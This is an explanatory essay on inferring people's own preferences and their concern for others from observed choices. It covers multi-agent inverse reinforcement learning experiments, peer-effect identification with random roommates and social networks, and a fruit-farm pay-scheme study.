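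Varying how much one person has at stake is safer. Suppose Bob prefers Thai to Italian by 1 unit and Thai to Indian by 3. If Ann cares about his dinner, his preference should shift her log-odds three times as much when the alternative to Thai is Indian as when it is Italian. If she only wants the glow, the shift should be 0.5 in both cases. This comparison doesn't require knowing Bob's β, because his own log-odds triple whatever β is.

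The two motives can also lead to different choices when someone else offers to help. Suppose Ann is about to buy Bob dinner and his sister offers to buy him the same meal. If Ann cares only that Bob has a good evening, she will be happy to let his sister pay. If she wants the pleasure of treating him, she may insist on paying, and an assistant that arranged for the sister to pay without telling Ann would not be helping her.

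## How well do algorithms recover the two in simulation?

The assistant in the restaurant examples knew everyone's habits exactly and had only a few unknowns to solve for. A practical algorithm works from a limited record of noisy choices and may face thousands of unknowns, so it has to search for rewards and caring weights that fit the choices well enough. Villin and Dimitrakakis developed two ways of searching and tested them on simulated people whose true rewards and caring weights they had set, so they could measure the errors in the estimates.

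Both methods are Bayesian. An explanation is a complete list of everyone's self-regarding rewards and caring weights. Each method starts from a prior, a judgement about how plausible each explanation is before seeing any data, and combines it with how well the explanation fits the recorded behaviour to get a posterior. A person keeps the same rewards and caring weight in every group, so a good explanation has to fit all the groups at once.

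### The direct method

The direct method tests an explanation by predicting behaviour from it:

1. Take a candidate explanation and calculate everyone's effective rewards in each group.
2. Draw a value of the noise parameter β from its prior, and compute each group's quantal response equilibrium.
3. Calculate how probable the recorded actions are in those equilibria.
4. Change the candidate slightly in the direction that makes the actions more probable and fits the prior better, add a little random noise, and start again.

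The random noise keeps the search moving among plausible explanations instead of converging on one, and the candidates it visits form a sample from the posterior.

Step 2 takes most of the computation. Everyone in a group responds to everyone else, so a small change to Ann's rewards can also change what Bob and Cara do. The algorithm therefore has to recompute every group's equilibrium each time it updates its estimates.

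### The policy-based method

The other method does not compute an equilibrium. It first estimates each group member's policy, the probability that they take each action in each situation. This requires little more than counting, but a short record leaves some doubt, so the method draws many plausible policies instead of settling on one. It then looks for rewards under which those policies would make sense.

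To judge this, Villin and Dimitrakakis use a gap function, Δ, which is zero if the group is in a quantal response equilibrium under the candidate rewards and grows as the behaviour departs from one. The candidate's weight is its prior plausibility multiplied by

e^(−cΔ),

where c sets how strictly the method expects people to be close to equilibrium.

They try two gap functions. The best-response gap measures how much a person could gain by switching to the best possible policy while the others kept theirs. This gain includes the small reward for unpredictability that leads to logit choices. To compute it, the algorithm has to solve that person's whole planning problem. The soft-response gap takes less computation, because the algorithm only calculates what each action is worth if everyone, including that person, behaves as usual afterwards. It then compares the person's actual choices with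 those the logit rule predicts from these values, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Both gaps use only the group member who fits worst.

For a single dinner with no consequences, the best-response gap is the soft-response gap divided by β. Suppose Ann picks Thai 97 percent of the time, β is 1, and one candidate gives her an effective preference of 1. The logit rule predicts that she picks Thai 73 percent of the time, and both gaps are 0.21. For a second candidate that gives her an effective preference of 3.5, both gaps are zero. With equal priors and c = 20, the first candidate's weight would be about 1.5 percent of the second's.

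In the policy-based method, the weights for each policy should strictly be divided by their total over all possible rewards. Calculating that total takes a lot of computation, so Villin and Dimitrakakis treat it as the same for every policy. When they estimated it for 200 policies in games of various sizes, it typically varied by no more than 20 percent.

Neither method can break an exact tie, such as the one between the three explanations of the friends' six dinner habits. Only the prior can favour one of them. A Bayesian method could report all three, but a search that moves in small steps may explore only one. In the version where the friends vote on tomorrow's restaurant, enough data would give the direct method's posterior three peaks. This is a counterexample to Villin and Dimitrakakis's argument that their prior makes the posterior strongly concave, which would give it a single peak.

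### Random games

The main test used randomly generated games with 512 situations and five actions. Three people played at a time, from a pool of four, so there were four possible groups. Each person had a reward of 1 for some combinations of situation and action and 0 for the rest, and a caring weight drawn from the range −5 to 5. Every method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each. Methods that used all four groups got 50 from each, and the others got all 200 from one group.

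For comparison, Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted two existing methods to include caring weights. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, MAMQL, which infers each person's reward while averaging over what the others are likely to do. The second is an older adversarial method, which trains imitators against a second network trained to distinguish their behaviour from the real recordings. Both received the true β, which the new methods did not have, but neither adapted method could combine several groups.

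The table gives the average error in the caring weights over ten runs and the average computing time. The error is scaled so that random guessing has an error of 1.

| Method | Groups | Caring-weight error | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-based, soft-response gap | 4 | 0.024 | 384 |
| Policy-based, soft-response gap | 1 | 0.352 | 296 |
| Policy-based, best-response gap | 4 | 0.392 | 684 |
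| Policy-based, best-response gap | 1 | 1.431 | 277 |
| Direct | 4 | 0.040 | 6,200 |
| Direct | 1 | 0.059 | 900 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.855 | 312 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 3.313 | 2,917 |

With four groups, the policy-based method using the soft-response gap was the most accurate and about 16 times as fast as the direct method. It also had the lowest error for the self-regarding rewards; MAMQL's error was more than 20 times as large. The choice of gap mattered as much as the number of groups, since the best-response gap did worse with four groups than the soft-response gap did with one.

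That last result is a little surprising. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) recommends a close relative of the best-response gap, one that adds up what all the players could gain, partly because the usual approach of fitting equilibrium conditions is very sensitive to noisy data. The soft-response gap also checks an equilibrium condition, that everyone follows the logit rule. But Villin and Dimitrakakis's simulated people followed that rule exactly, which may have given this gap an advantage it would not have with real people.

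### How accurate is an error of 0.024?

The errors are mean squared errors, which makes small ones look smaller. If random guessing means drawing a weight uniformly between −5 and 5, an error of 0.024 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.6. That is small relative to the full range, but it is more than half the distance between a selfish person and someone who values the others' average gain as much as their own, and most real people probably fall somewhere in that part of the scale. With one group, the same method typically missed by about 2.4, compared with 2.9 for an algorithm that ignored the data and labeled everyone selfish.

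The direct method's good performance with one group needs explaining, because one group should not be enough. In each of the 512 situations, a person's choice among five actions gives four log-odds, or 2,048 numbers in total. The algorithm has to estimate 2,561 numbers, made up of 2,560 rewards and a caring weight. Yet its error was only 0.059, a typical miss of about 1.

Villin and Dimitrakakis call this surprising and don't explain it, but the limits on rewards probably help. All the methods assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in these games every true reward is at one end of that range. Many of the bonuses that would leave behaviour unchanged would push some rewards below 0 or above 1, so the methods can rule them out. The prior can help choose among the remaining explanations. Real people's rewards don't come with known limits, so this success may not carry over to them.

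It also changes how we should read the headline comparison. Part of the fall in error from 0.352 to 0.024 reflects the policy-based method's weakness when it has only one group, rather than the benefit of seeing people in different company. The direct method's error was only 0.059 with the same single-group recordings. Adding three more groups reduced it to 0.040, a difference of less than two standard errors.

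The advantage of several groups was clearer in smaller games with 16 situations, where four people from a pool of six played at a time. Recovering rewards and caring weights from one group was extremely difficult, but five groups were enough to reduce the ambiguity substantially. Using all 15 possible groups was not necessarily better, because the total number of recordings was fixed and each extra group left less evidence of how people behaved in the others. The direct method also became less accurate as the total number of recordings grew. Villin and Dimitrakakis suspect this is because equilibria are harder to fit to larger datasets.

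### A kinder partner in the kitchen

The second experiment tested whether the estimates were good enough to act on. Three simulated chefs worked two per shift in a small kitchen from a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. They had to carry tomatoes to a pot, cook soup and deliver it. They could help each other by passing ingredients or get in each other's way by blocking the pot. One chef enjoyed delivering, another enjoyed cooking and the third enjoyed both. All were selfish or mildly antisocial, with caring weights between −0.25 and 0.

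Each algorithm received 1,000 recordings, either all from one pair or divided among the three pairs. An AI partner then took the place of one chef in that first pair. It maximised

r̂₁ + λ r̂₂,

where r̂₁ is the estimated reward of the chef it replaced, r̂₂ is the estimated reward of the remaining chef, and λ is a caring weight that the researchers chose. Villin and Dimitrakakis varied λ from −8 to 8. They compared how well the remaining chef did with this partner and with an ideal partner that knew the true rewards. The table gives average errors over five runs, and lower is better.

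| Method | Caring weights | Self-regarding rewards | Difference from ideal partner's behaviour | Difference in chef's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-response gap, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| Soft-response gap, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Copying recorded behaviour | – | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

With three pairs, the partner behaved almost like the ideal one over the whole range of λ, although the method had not been trained on any chef who cared about anyone else. With MAMQL, a rival method, a kinder setting did not help the chef and sometimes did harm.

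The restaurant example shows how this can happen. Suppose Ann likes Thai by 3, while Bob likes it by 0.5 but is mildly spiteful towards her, with a caring weight of −0.25. His effective preference is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. An assistant that mistakes this for his own taste will conclude that he prefers Italian. Now suppose an AI partner with the same taste as Ann takes her place. With β = 1, raising its kindness setting λ from 0 to 8 reduces how often it picks Thai, the food Bob likes, from 95 to 73 percent.

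The partner doesn't use the chefs' estimated caring weights, because the researchers replace them with a λ of their own. It needs an estimate of each chef's rewards that isn't distorted by the chef's ill will. That is fortunate, because the estimated weights in this test are less accurate than they look. If random guessing again means picking any weight between −5 and 5, an error of 0.008 is a typical miss of about 0.26, which is as wide as the whole range of the true weights. An algorithm that called all three chefs selfish would have had an error of only about 0.0025.

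Copying the recorded behaviour gave the chef the worst outcome, although it came closer to the ideal partner's behaviour than MAMQL did. Evidently, behaviour that is close to ideal on average can still lead to a bad outcome for the other person if it differs at moments that matter to them.

### What the simulations make easy

The simulated people fit the model perfectly. Each has one caring weight for everybody, knows everyone else's rewards and chooses by the logit rule with the same β. The soft-response gap measures behaviour against the logit rule, although Villin and Dimitrakakis present the policy-based method as free of assumptions about rationality. The method allows people to depart from that rule but treats every departure as a mistake. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that it is unclear whether either gap captures the ways humans are irrational.

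Their simulated people also never return a favour. The agents in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) allow for this by estimating a partner's tendency to reciprocate together with its caring weight, noise and general bias towards cooperating. The study mainly tests whether these estimates help agents cooperate. They help only modestly, and an agent's own caring weight matters much more. In a single game, a bias towards cooperating can look much like concern for the partner, so estimating the four quantities together doesn't guarantee that the data can separate them.

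The algorithms also start with an exact model of how actions change the situation. An assistant in a real home would have to estimate this model. Liao and colleagues estimate both the model and the rewards from recorded play, but only for zero-sum games.

The simulations also used a lot of data. The 200 recordings contain 200,000 steps, which Ann and Bob would need more than 3,800 years to produce if they dined once a week. The kitchen recordings contain a million steps. The kitchen, with 3,420 possible situations, was the largest that Villin and Dimitrakakis could fit into their graphics card's memory.

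The results also depend on some settings. Both methods struggled when people chose almost at random, since such choices carry little information, and when people were so consistent that they almost never took a worse option. The soft-response version was stable for β between 0.05 and 0.5. The prior on β mattered little, but the prior on rewards mattered a lot. When it was too tight or too loose, both methods recovered rewards and caring weights poorly, and when it was nearly flat, the reward estimates were no better than random guesses. Caring weights were more sensitive to such settings than rewards. In a simulation, researchers can compare the results with the truth and find settings that work. With real people, they could check only how well the estimates predict behaviour, and a wrong explanation may predict it equally well.

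### Inferring rewards from real social behaviour

Other recent studies have applied inverse reinforcement learning to real animals and people, but none separately estimates how much an individual cares about others and what that individual wants for itself.

*MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of mice that received a reward only if both went to the same place. Its method learns from a fixed set of recordings and doesn't need to know how actions change the situation, so it avoids one of the limits above. In each of the five pairs, one mouse led and the other followed. The rewards it inferred for leaders depended mainly on their own location, while those for followers rose steeply when they were close to their partner.

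This does not establish affection, because a follower might like company or might have learned that it gets nothing unless both animals arrive. To keep the problem manageable, Zhang and colleagues allowed rewards to depend only on each mouse's position and the distance between them, so a wish to be in the right place together could look like a liking for closeness. They say they are looking for rewards compatible with the behaviour, not the unique true ones.

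*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games. In each round, players decide how much money to put into a shared pot, which benefits the group but costs the contributor. The model assumes people have two hidden reward functions, one cooperative and one uncooperative, and can switch between them. About 21 percent of participants were "Switchers", who changed from one to the other in nearly half of all rounds.

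The cooperative reward function could reflect concern for others, a hope that they will reciprocate, or confusion about the rules, and the model doesn't distinguish between these. Switching is also a problem for value learners, because an algorithm that fitted one fixed caring weight to a Switcher would get an average that described neither state. This may be less serious over longer periods, since Switchers made up 41 percent of players in seven-round games and none in thirty-round games. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people try out strategies at first and then settle on one.

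The study that comes closest to measuring caring also used a version of *Overcooked*. In *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025), 300 American adults made onion soup in a kitchen where they could give onions to another chef, who had a longer walk to the onion store. The other chef was a computer program, though the players didn't know this. Players who identified as Latino initially shared 0.24 onions per soup delivered, compared with 0.14 for those who identified as White. The algorithm learned one reward function for each group, with separate values for having onions in one's own pot and for the other chef having an onion. The value for the other chef having an onion was higher for the Latino group, as the difference in sharing would suggest.

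This distinguishes getting onions from giving them, but the value placed on giving is not yet a caring weight, because it could reflect concern for the other chef, a sense of fairness or the pleasure of being generous. That value also describes a group's average behaviour, not any one person's. Sharing also depended on how others had treated the players. Halfway through, they switched to the harder side of the kitchen, where the program helped a randomly chosen half of them. Back on the easier side, those who had been helped shared markedly more than before, while the rest shared about the same amount.

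## What if people choose their own company?

Changing who Ann eats with separates her taste from her concern for others only if her taste stays the same. The examples so far assumed this. But Ann often arranges her own dinners, and she may choose whom to call based on what she feels like eating.

Suppose Ann is selfish (λ_A = 0) and always picks the restaurant. On some nights she wants Thai food at strength 3 and calls Bob, who likes it too (x_B = 1). On other nights she wants it at only strength 1.5 and calls Cara, who much prefers Italian (x_C = −2). With β = 1, Ann picks Thai 95 percent of the time with Bob (log-odds of 3) and 82 percent of the time with Cara (log-odds of 1.5).

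The assistant knows β and has learned Bob's and Cara's tastes from their solo meals, but it takes Ann's taste as fixed. It therefore solves

x_A + λ_A = 3

x_A − 2λ_A = 1.5

and gets x_A = 2.5 and λ_A = 0.5. The fit is perfect, and a selfish Ann appears to count her friends' gains at half the value of her own. More dinners only make the assistant surer of this. If it later books a table for Ann and an acquaintance who prefers Italian by 6 units, it will choose Italian, although Ann would rather have Thai and doesn't mind what the acquaintance gets.

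Write t_B for Ann's taste on her nights with Bob and t_C for her taste on her nights with Cara. The assistant's estimate is then

λ_A + (t_B − t_C) / (x_B − x_C).

The second term is the error from self-selection, which here is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. This error can also hide real concern. If Ann's caring weight were 0.5 and she called Bob on her mild nights and Cara on her strong ones, her log-odds would be 2 with either, and she would look selfish.

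Solo meals were useful before, but here they reveal a mistake only by luck. If Ann eats alone on nights when she wants Thai at strength 2, the assistant infers a caring weight of 1 from her dinners with Bob and 0.25 from her dinners with Cara, and the conflict shows that something is wrong. If she eats alone on nights when she wants it at strength 2.5, all three kinds of evening lead the assistant to the same wrong answer.

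### Shared circumstances

Ann's taste can also differ between companions when she doesn't choose them. Suppose she normally wants Thai at 1.5, but her work takes her to Bob's part of town every Tuesday, and the Thai restaurant there is so good that she wants it at 3. She eats with Bob on Tuesdays and with Cara on Thursdays. Her choices have the same log-odds as before, so the assistant again infers a caring weight of 0.5. Here t_B and t_C differ because of the restaurant, not because of whom Ann calls.

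To avoid both errors, the assistant needs exogenous group variation, meaning changes in company that don't depend on Ann's own tastes or circumstances. Suppose she tosses a coin to decide whom to call. Half of her nights with each friend are now strong nights and half are mild ones, so if she is selfish she picks Thai 89 percent of the time with both, and the assistant correctly infers a weight of zero. (If her weight were 0.5, it would infer 0.47, because averaging over different nights slightly flattens the log-odds.)

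Choosing company by coin flip doesn't remove the effect of the good restaurant, though. If Bob always insists on eating near his office, Ann eats at that restaurant whenever she eats with him, even if the coin chose him, and the estimate goes back to 0.5. Random company removes only the differences that existed before people met, not those that the company brings.

### Drawing lots for roommates

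Dartmouth College in New Hampshire began assigning first-year students to rooms at random in 1993. Each student returned a form with yes-or-no answers about smoking, music while studying, late hours and neatness. The housing office sorted the forms into 32 piles by gender and answers, shuffled each pile by hand, and filled each room from a single pile. Sacerdote (2001) used the results in *Peer Effects with Random Assignment* to measure how roommates affect each other.

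The college assigned roommates at random to the 1,589 students in the study and, as expected, roommates' test scores and school records were unrelated. In earlier classes, where the college had not assigned roommates at random, the relationship between their maths scores was five standard errors from zero. A researcher studying those classes could have mistaken similarity between students who ended up together for their influence on each other.

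Using the random draw of roommates, Sacerdote found that students whose roommate joined a fraternity or sorority were about 8 percentage points more likely to join one themselves. Students could not join until their second year, when only 16 percent still lived with any of the same roommates. In two-person rooms where both students joined, 27 percent of pairs chose the same house, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. Roommates had no detectable effect on each other's choice of major.

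The effect on grades was modest. A roommate from the top quarter of the intake, judged by school record and test scores, raised a student's first-year average by about 0.05 or 0.06 on a four-point scale. Students' averages were also 0.12 higher for each extra point in their roommate's average, but Manski's reflection problem still applies to this number despite the lottery, because both students earned their grades after the draw and could have affected each other's.

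Shared circumstances could still have explained the relation between roommates' grades, since a noisy building could lower everyone's grades. Sacerdote still found the relation when he compared students within the same building, and a student's grades were unrelated to those of a randomly chosen student on the same floor. Neither check would have ruled out a problem confined to one room, such as a broken heater.

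The lottery's benefits also last only as long as people stay where it put them. In the 2000 working-paper version of the study, Sacerdote reports that sociable students tended to keep their roommates in the second year, while academically able students were less likely to. An assistant that learned from second-year rooms would again be learning from people who chose their own company. The published study therefore uses the original assignment, even for the few students who moved during the first year.

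### Random within a pool

The Dartmouth draw was random only among students whose forms were in the same pile. Economists call such a pile a pool or an urn, and many studies depend on one. Golf tournaments, for example, draw playing partners within a category of player, and universities draw study groups within a course. Researchers have to compare people within the same pool. If Ann's dining club draws pairs separately among lovers of spicy food and among everyone else, and Ann is in the spicy-food pool, she will meet more Thai enthusiasts than the average member. Comparing her with people in the other pool would bring back the selection problem.

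Random pairing can also mislead researchers when the pool is small. Suppose four people with tastes for Thai of 0, 1, 2 and 3 draw partners at random. Nobody can draw themselves, so the person with a taste of 3 gets a partner whose taste is 1 on average, while the person with a taste of 0 gets one whose taste is 2 on average. Even a fair draw therefore creates a negative relation between partners' tastes. A researcher who expects no relation may suspect cheating, or miss a real peer effect that the negative relation offsets.

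Zeng's *Estimation and Inference for Peer Effects under Conditional Random Assignment* (2026) offers a method that allows for this. It subtracts b times the companions' average behaviour from each person's own, and estimates the peer effect as the value of b that leaves only the built-in negative relation. Applying the method to traits people had before the draw measures how far the draw was from random. Applying it to later behaviour, together with data on companions' characteristics, separates the influence of what companions do from that of what they are like.

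The method works even if all groups are the same size and some people's behaviour is more erratic than others', but it requires the unexplained part of each person's behaviour to be independent of everyone else's. A shock to a whole group, such as a bad teacher, looks just like influence within the group. Zeng acknowledges this and suggests using outside instruments or making further assumptions when such shocks are likely.

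In university study groups, Zeng found that companions' personalities had a positive direct effect on some traits, but a negative response to companions' current behaviour partly offset it. A simpler analysis would have shown only the positive total. That total would be enough for the assistant to predict the effect of a new seating plan, but not to predict reliably what happens if one member of the group changes.

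### Daily rotation

Some employers change work groups every day, as the farm did in the fruit-picking study described in the next section. Rotation lets us compare Ann's choices on different days, so lasting differences between people cancel out. If her office seats her with Bob one day and Cara the next, it doesn't matter that she likes Thai more than most of her colleagues do.

Ann's changing moods still matter, because the comparison works only if whoever draws up the rota ignores what people want that day. A considerate manager who seats Ann with Bob whenever she wants Thai would recreate the opening example.

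The researcher also has to allow for any effect that people's past company has on their choices today. Kremer and Levy (2003), in *Peer Effects and Alcohol Use Among College Students*, studied students assigned roommates by lottery and found that the effect of starting out with a roommate who drank persisted and possibly grew. They think their results fit a change in students' preferences better than a change in the resources available to them. If a month of lunches with Bob gives Ann a lasting taste for Thai, her later choices with Cara will partly reflect Bob's influence, so comparing her choices with Bob to those with Cara will understate that influence.

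### Friends of friends

Most records of social life come from people who chose their friends rather than being assigned them at random. *Identification of peer effects through social networks* (Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, 2009) showed that gaps in a friendship network can solve at least the reflection problem. The method uses an instrument, something that changes the behaviour of a person's friends and affects the person only through that change.

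Take a chain of three people in which Bob influences Ann and Cara influences Bob, but Ann and Cara have never met. As in the office example, each person's meals out depend on their own enthusiasm for restaurants (with effect c), their friend's meals out (b) and their friend's enthusiasm (d). Suppose Cara is one point more enthusiastic. Then

- Cara eats out c more times a month,
- Bob eats out bc + d more times, because he responds both to her meals and to her enthusiasm,
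- Ann eats out b(bc + d) more times, because Cara reaches her only through Bob's meals.

Dividing Ann's response by Bob's gives b. For example, if c = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 0.2, Bob goes out 0.7 times more and Ann 0.35 times more. The chain also separates two cases that looked the same in the office. Ann's response to Cara's extra point is 0.25 if b = 0.5 and d = 0, but zero if b = 0 and d = 1.

The chain works because Ann and Cara are not friends. If they were, Cara's enthusiasm could affect Ann directly, and the ratio would no longer isolate Bob's behaviour. Bramoullé and colleagues prove that one missing link of this kind in a network is enough for identification, provided that Bob responds to Cara at all. If everyone in the network may also share an unmeasured influence, such as a cheap local restaurant, the method uses differences between friends, and two people three links apart are enough.

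This deals with circumstances that the whole network shares, but not with how people chose their friends. In an example from Bramoullé and colleagues, popular students befriend each other and also join more clubs. If the researcher can't measure popularity, the estimates will be wrong however many students there are. Likewise, Ann, Bob and Cara may form a chain because all three love eating out. Cara's enthusiasm would then predict Ann's meals even if Bob had no influence on Ann.

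One answer is to model how friendships form and estimate that model together with the peer effect, but the estimate is then reliable only if the friendship model is accurate. Another is to look for people who aren't directly linked in a network formed by chance. In their later survey, Bramoullé and colleagues describe a study of students at Bocconi University in Milan, which had randomly assigned them to classes for compulsory courses. The researchers counted two students as peers if they had shared enough of these classes. Ann might be a peer of Bob, and Bob of Cara, but not Ann of Cara, for reasons unrelated to their tastes. Cara's characteristics could then serve as an instrument without the worry about selection.

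### Identified, but barely

A peer effect can be identified in a network and still be very hard to measure precisely. Bramoullé and colleagues applied their method to 55,208 American school students, scoring each from 0 to 4 on how many clubs, sports and other organised activities they took part in. They estimated that a one-point rise in friends' average score raises a student's own score by 0.47, with a standard error of 0.26. Even with this many students, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.03, which is essentially no influence, to 0.97, which is near-complete imitation.

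They then simulated a school of 240 students in which the true effect was 0.47 and friendships formed at random. The typical standard error rose steeply with the number of friends.

| Average number of friends | Standard error of the peer effect |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 0.23 |
| 24 | 0.41 |
| 48 | 1.10 |
| 120 | 24 |

Wang and Jadbabaie (2025) explain why in *Weak Identification in Peer Effects Estimation*. The more friends people have, the more alike their friends' averages become. If Ann and Bob each have a hundred friends, and people's enthusiasm has nothing to do with who their friends are, both circles will have about the same average enthusiasm, leaving little to compare. Economists call this weak identification.

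Wang and Jadbabaie prove that ordinary regression then overstates the strength of the peer effect, and that the error doesn't disappear as the network grows. The instrument method's estimate approaches the true value in random networks that are not too dense, but slowly. Its typical error is proportional to the number of friends each person has divided by the square root of the number of people, so if everyone has twice as many friends, researchers need four times as many people for the same precision.

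They suggest replacing averages with sums, which differ more between people as long as some have more friends than others. This usually restores the normal precision. But it also changes the claim about behaviour. Ann now responds to the total number of meals her friends eat out, so making more friends would by itself change what she does. A researcher should have a reason to believe this other than statistical convenience.

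Networks with very few links have a different problem. Canen and Chadha (2026), in *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model*, look at a network of US Congress members linked by the schools they attended. At least half of the members have no links, and so no friends of friends. The instrument is therefore zero for most members and depends heavily on a few well-connected ones. Canen and Chadha show that in random networks that become sparser as they grow, the number relating the instrument to friends' behaviour doesn't settle on any value. In very dense networks, it shrinks towards zero. The method works best at densities in between, though even there many isolated people can make it weak.

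Their main solution adapts an old procedure, the Anderson–Rubin test, to networks. For each possible value of b, the test subtracts b times the friends' behaviour from each person's own. It rejects that value if the characteristics of friends of friends still help to predict what is left. The values it doesn't reject form a confidence interval that remains valid when the instrument is weak, though it may be very wide. Canen and Chadha applied the test to a study of how armed groups in the Second Congo War responded to fighting by their allies and enemies. The intervals became much wider than in the original study and included zero.

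Tchuente (2026), in *Who Matters to Whom?*, tries to get more information from the same network. Instruments are also weak in close-knit circles, where most friends of friends are already friends. But if Ann follows her most enthusiastic friend more than the others, some paths through the network carry more influence, and an instrument that gives those paths more weight may stay informative when a plain count of links doesn't. The researcher again has to make an extra assumption, this time about how much weight people give each friend.

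### From company to caring

Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether Ann eats with Bob or Cara, nothing else differs between the evenings, and her log-odds of picking Thai are still 3 with Bob and 1.5 with Cara. The assistant can then infer that eating with Bob instead of Cara raises her log-odds by 1.5. To get a caring weight of 0.5, it has to divide this by 3, the difference between Bob's and Cara's tastes, which assumes that nothing else about them matters to Ann.

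Random assignment can't justify that assumption. In their survey, Bramoullé and colleagues give the example of roommates who smoke. If students randomly assigned a smoker get worse grades, living with a smoker caused the drop, but the smoking itself may not have, because smokers may also drink more, for example. Krauth (2020), in *Peers as treatments*, builds this distinction into the definition of a peer effect by treating each companion as a whole, like a medical treatment with unknown ingredients. Random assignment then shows the average effect of replacing one kind of companion with another, but not how that effect comes about.

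The 1.5 could therefore have several causes. Ann may care about her friends' dinners, with a taste of 2.5 and a caring weight of 0.5. She may have a taste of 2.25 and get 0.75 units of warm glow from picking whatever her companion prefers. Bob may talk about noodles until she values them at 3 instead of 1.5. Or he may know the owner of the Thai restaurant, who brings the table free starters worth 1.5 units to her. The last two explanations are consistent with Ann being selfish.

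If the assistant only has to predict what Ann will pick the next time she is randomly seated with Bob, it doesn't need to choose between them. Predictions about new arrangements are riskier. Researchers used peer effects from randomly formed squadrons at the US Air Force Academy to design squadrons they expected to do better. The designed groups did worse than random groups, and Bramoullé and colleagues suspect the main reason was that nobody knew what had caused the original effects.

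The earlier test for warm glow, which varies what one companion has at stake, also helps here. Suppose a lottery sometimes gives Bob, and only Bob, a free dessert at the Thai restaurant, and Ann knows when he has won. If the dessert is worth 2 units to him, her log-odds should rise by 2λ_A, where λ_A is her caring weight. The rise is 1 if that weight is 0.5, and zero under the other three explanations. But the assistant still needs a common scale for Bob's gains and Ann's.

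## What have workplaces and households revealed about caring?

Money can provide the common scale that the restaurant lacks. When an employer pays by results, the pay formula shows exactly how much one person's effort raises or lowers a colleague's earnings. *Relative and Absolute Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2004) used records from a British fruit farm to estimate how much weight pickers gave to their co-workers' pay. The journal version, *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (2005), added a test that changed what the estimate means.

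### A farm that changed its pay scheme

The farm hired seasonal workers from Eastern and Central Europe, who lived on site. It electronically recorded how much each worker picked on each field every day. The main sample covers 142 workers, 22 fields and 108 days in the summer of 2002.

For the first 54 days, workers' pay depended on how much they picked relative to each other. The farm set a target hourly wage for the average picker and divided it by the field's average hourly output to get a rate per kilogram. If the target is £5 and ten people each pick 10 kg an hour, the rate is 50p and everyone earns £5. If one of them picks 15 kg, the average rises to 10.5 kg and the rate falls to about 47.6p. She earns £7.14 an hour and the other nine earn £4.76 each, so the nine together lose the £2.14 that she gains.

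The managers had chosen this scheme because it protected workers' pay from bad weather and poor fields, which lower everyone's output and so raise the rate per kilogram. But they thought people were picking too little, so they switched to piece rates for the last 54 days. A supervisor set the rate before work began and could not revise it, so picking faster no longer lowered anyone else's pay.

The farm announced the change on the day it took effect and kept the tasks, technology and managers the same, so Bandiera and colleagues could compare the same people before and after. The groups also changed daily, which let the researchers compare one worker's output alongside different coworkers. They learned from a survey who was friends with whom.

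Under piece rates, the average worker picked at least 50 percent more per hour without any loss of quality. The supervisors' rates were generally what the old formula would have produced at the new level of output, so the average picker worked much harder for about the same hourly pay.

### Where the caring weight enters

To see how a pay scheme can reveal caring, write e_i for picker i's effort, which we can measure by the fruit she picks, and ē for the average effort of all N pickers. Let φ be the value a picker gets from her pay, measured in multiples of the target wage. Effort costs her θ_i e_i² / 2, where a lower θ_i means that she finds picking easier. Under relative pay, a picker with caring weight λ_i maximises

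φ(e_i / ē) + λ_i Σ φ(e_j / ē) − θ_i e_i² / 2,

where the sum runs over her co-workers. The weight applies in full to each of them, whereas Villin and Dimitrakakis apply theirs to the others' average. In a field of 40 people, a weight of 0.65 here would be about 25 on their scale.

Suppose all the pickers are alike, so that everyone chooses the same effort e. One more unit of effort raises a picker's own relative pay by (1 − 1/N) / e. The 1/N appears because she also raises the average against which the farm measures her. As in the numerical example, her co-workers together lose what she gains. She stops when the benefit of a little more effort, less λ times the harm to the others, equals its cost:

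(1 − λ)(1 − 1/N) φ′(1) / e = θ e.

Under a piece rate of r, she maximises

φ(r e_i) + λ_i Σ φ(r e_j) − θ_i e_i² / 2.

Her effort no longer appears in anyone else's pay. However much she cares about the others, the middle term is the same whatever she does, and it vanishes when we differentiate with respect to e_i:

r φ′(r e_i) = θ_i e_i.

The farm in effect set r at 1/ē, which turns this condition into φ′(1) / e = θ e for identical pickers. Comparing the two conditions gives

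effort under relative pay / effort under piece rates = √[(1 − λ)(1 − 1/N)].

Piece rates thus play the same role as Ann's solo meals. They show how hard a person finds the work, and her behaviour under relative pay then shows how much weight she gives to the others. The table gives the formula's predictions for a field of 40 identical pickers.

| Caring weight, λ | Effort under relative pay, compared with piece rates | Rise in output after the switch |
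|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 43% |
| 0.65 | 58% | 71% |
| 1 | 0% | – |

If workers valued each other's pay as much as their own (λ = 1), nobody would pick anything under relative pay, because the total pay is fixed and effort only tires people out. The workers' actual effort under relative pay was too high to fit that case, and a rise of 50 percent is far too big for selfish pickers.

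In this simplified version, a 50 percent rise implies a weight of about 0.54. The journal version, which allows for differences in ability, gives an average weight of 0.65. At that weight, the picker who gained £2.14 would have counted her co-workers' loss as £1.39, so working faster would have seemed worth only 75p to her.

The friendship survey seemed to support this reading. Under relative pay, people picked less when friends made up a larger share of their group. Under piece rates, working with friends made no difference. If friends had merely distracted each other by chatting, they would have slowed down under both schemes.

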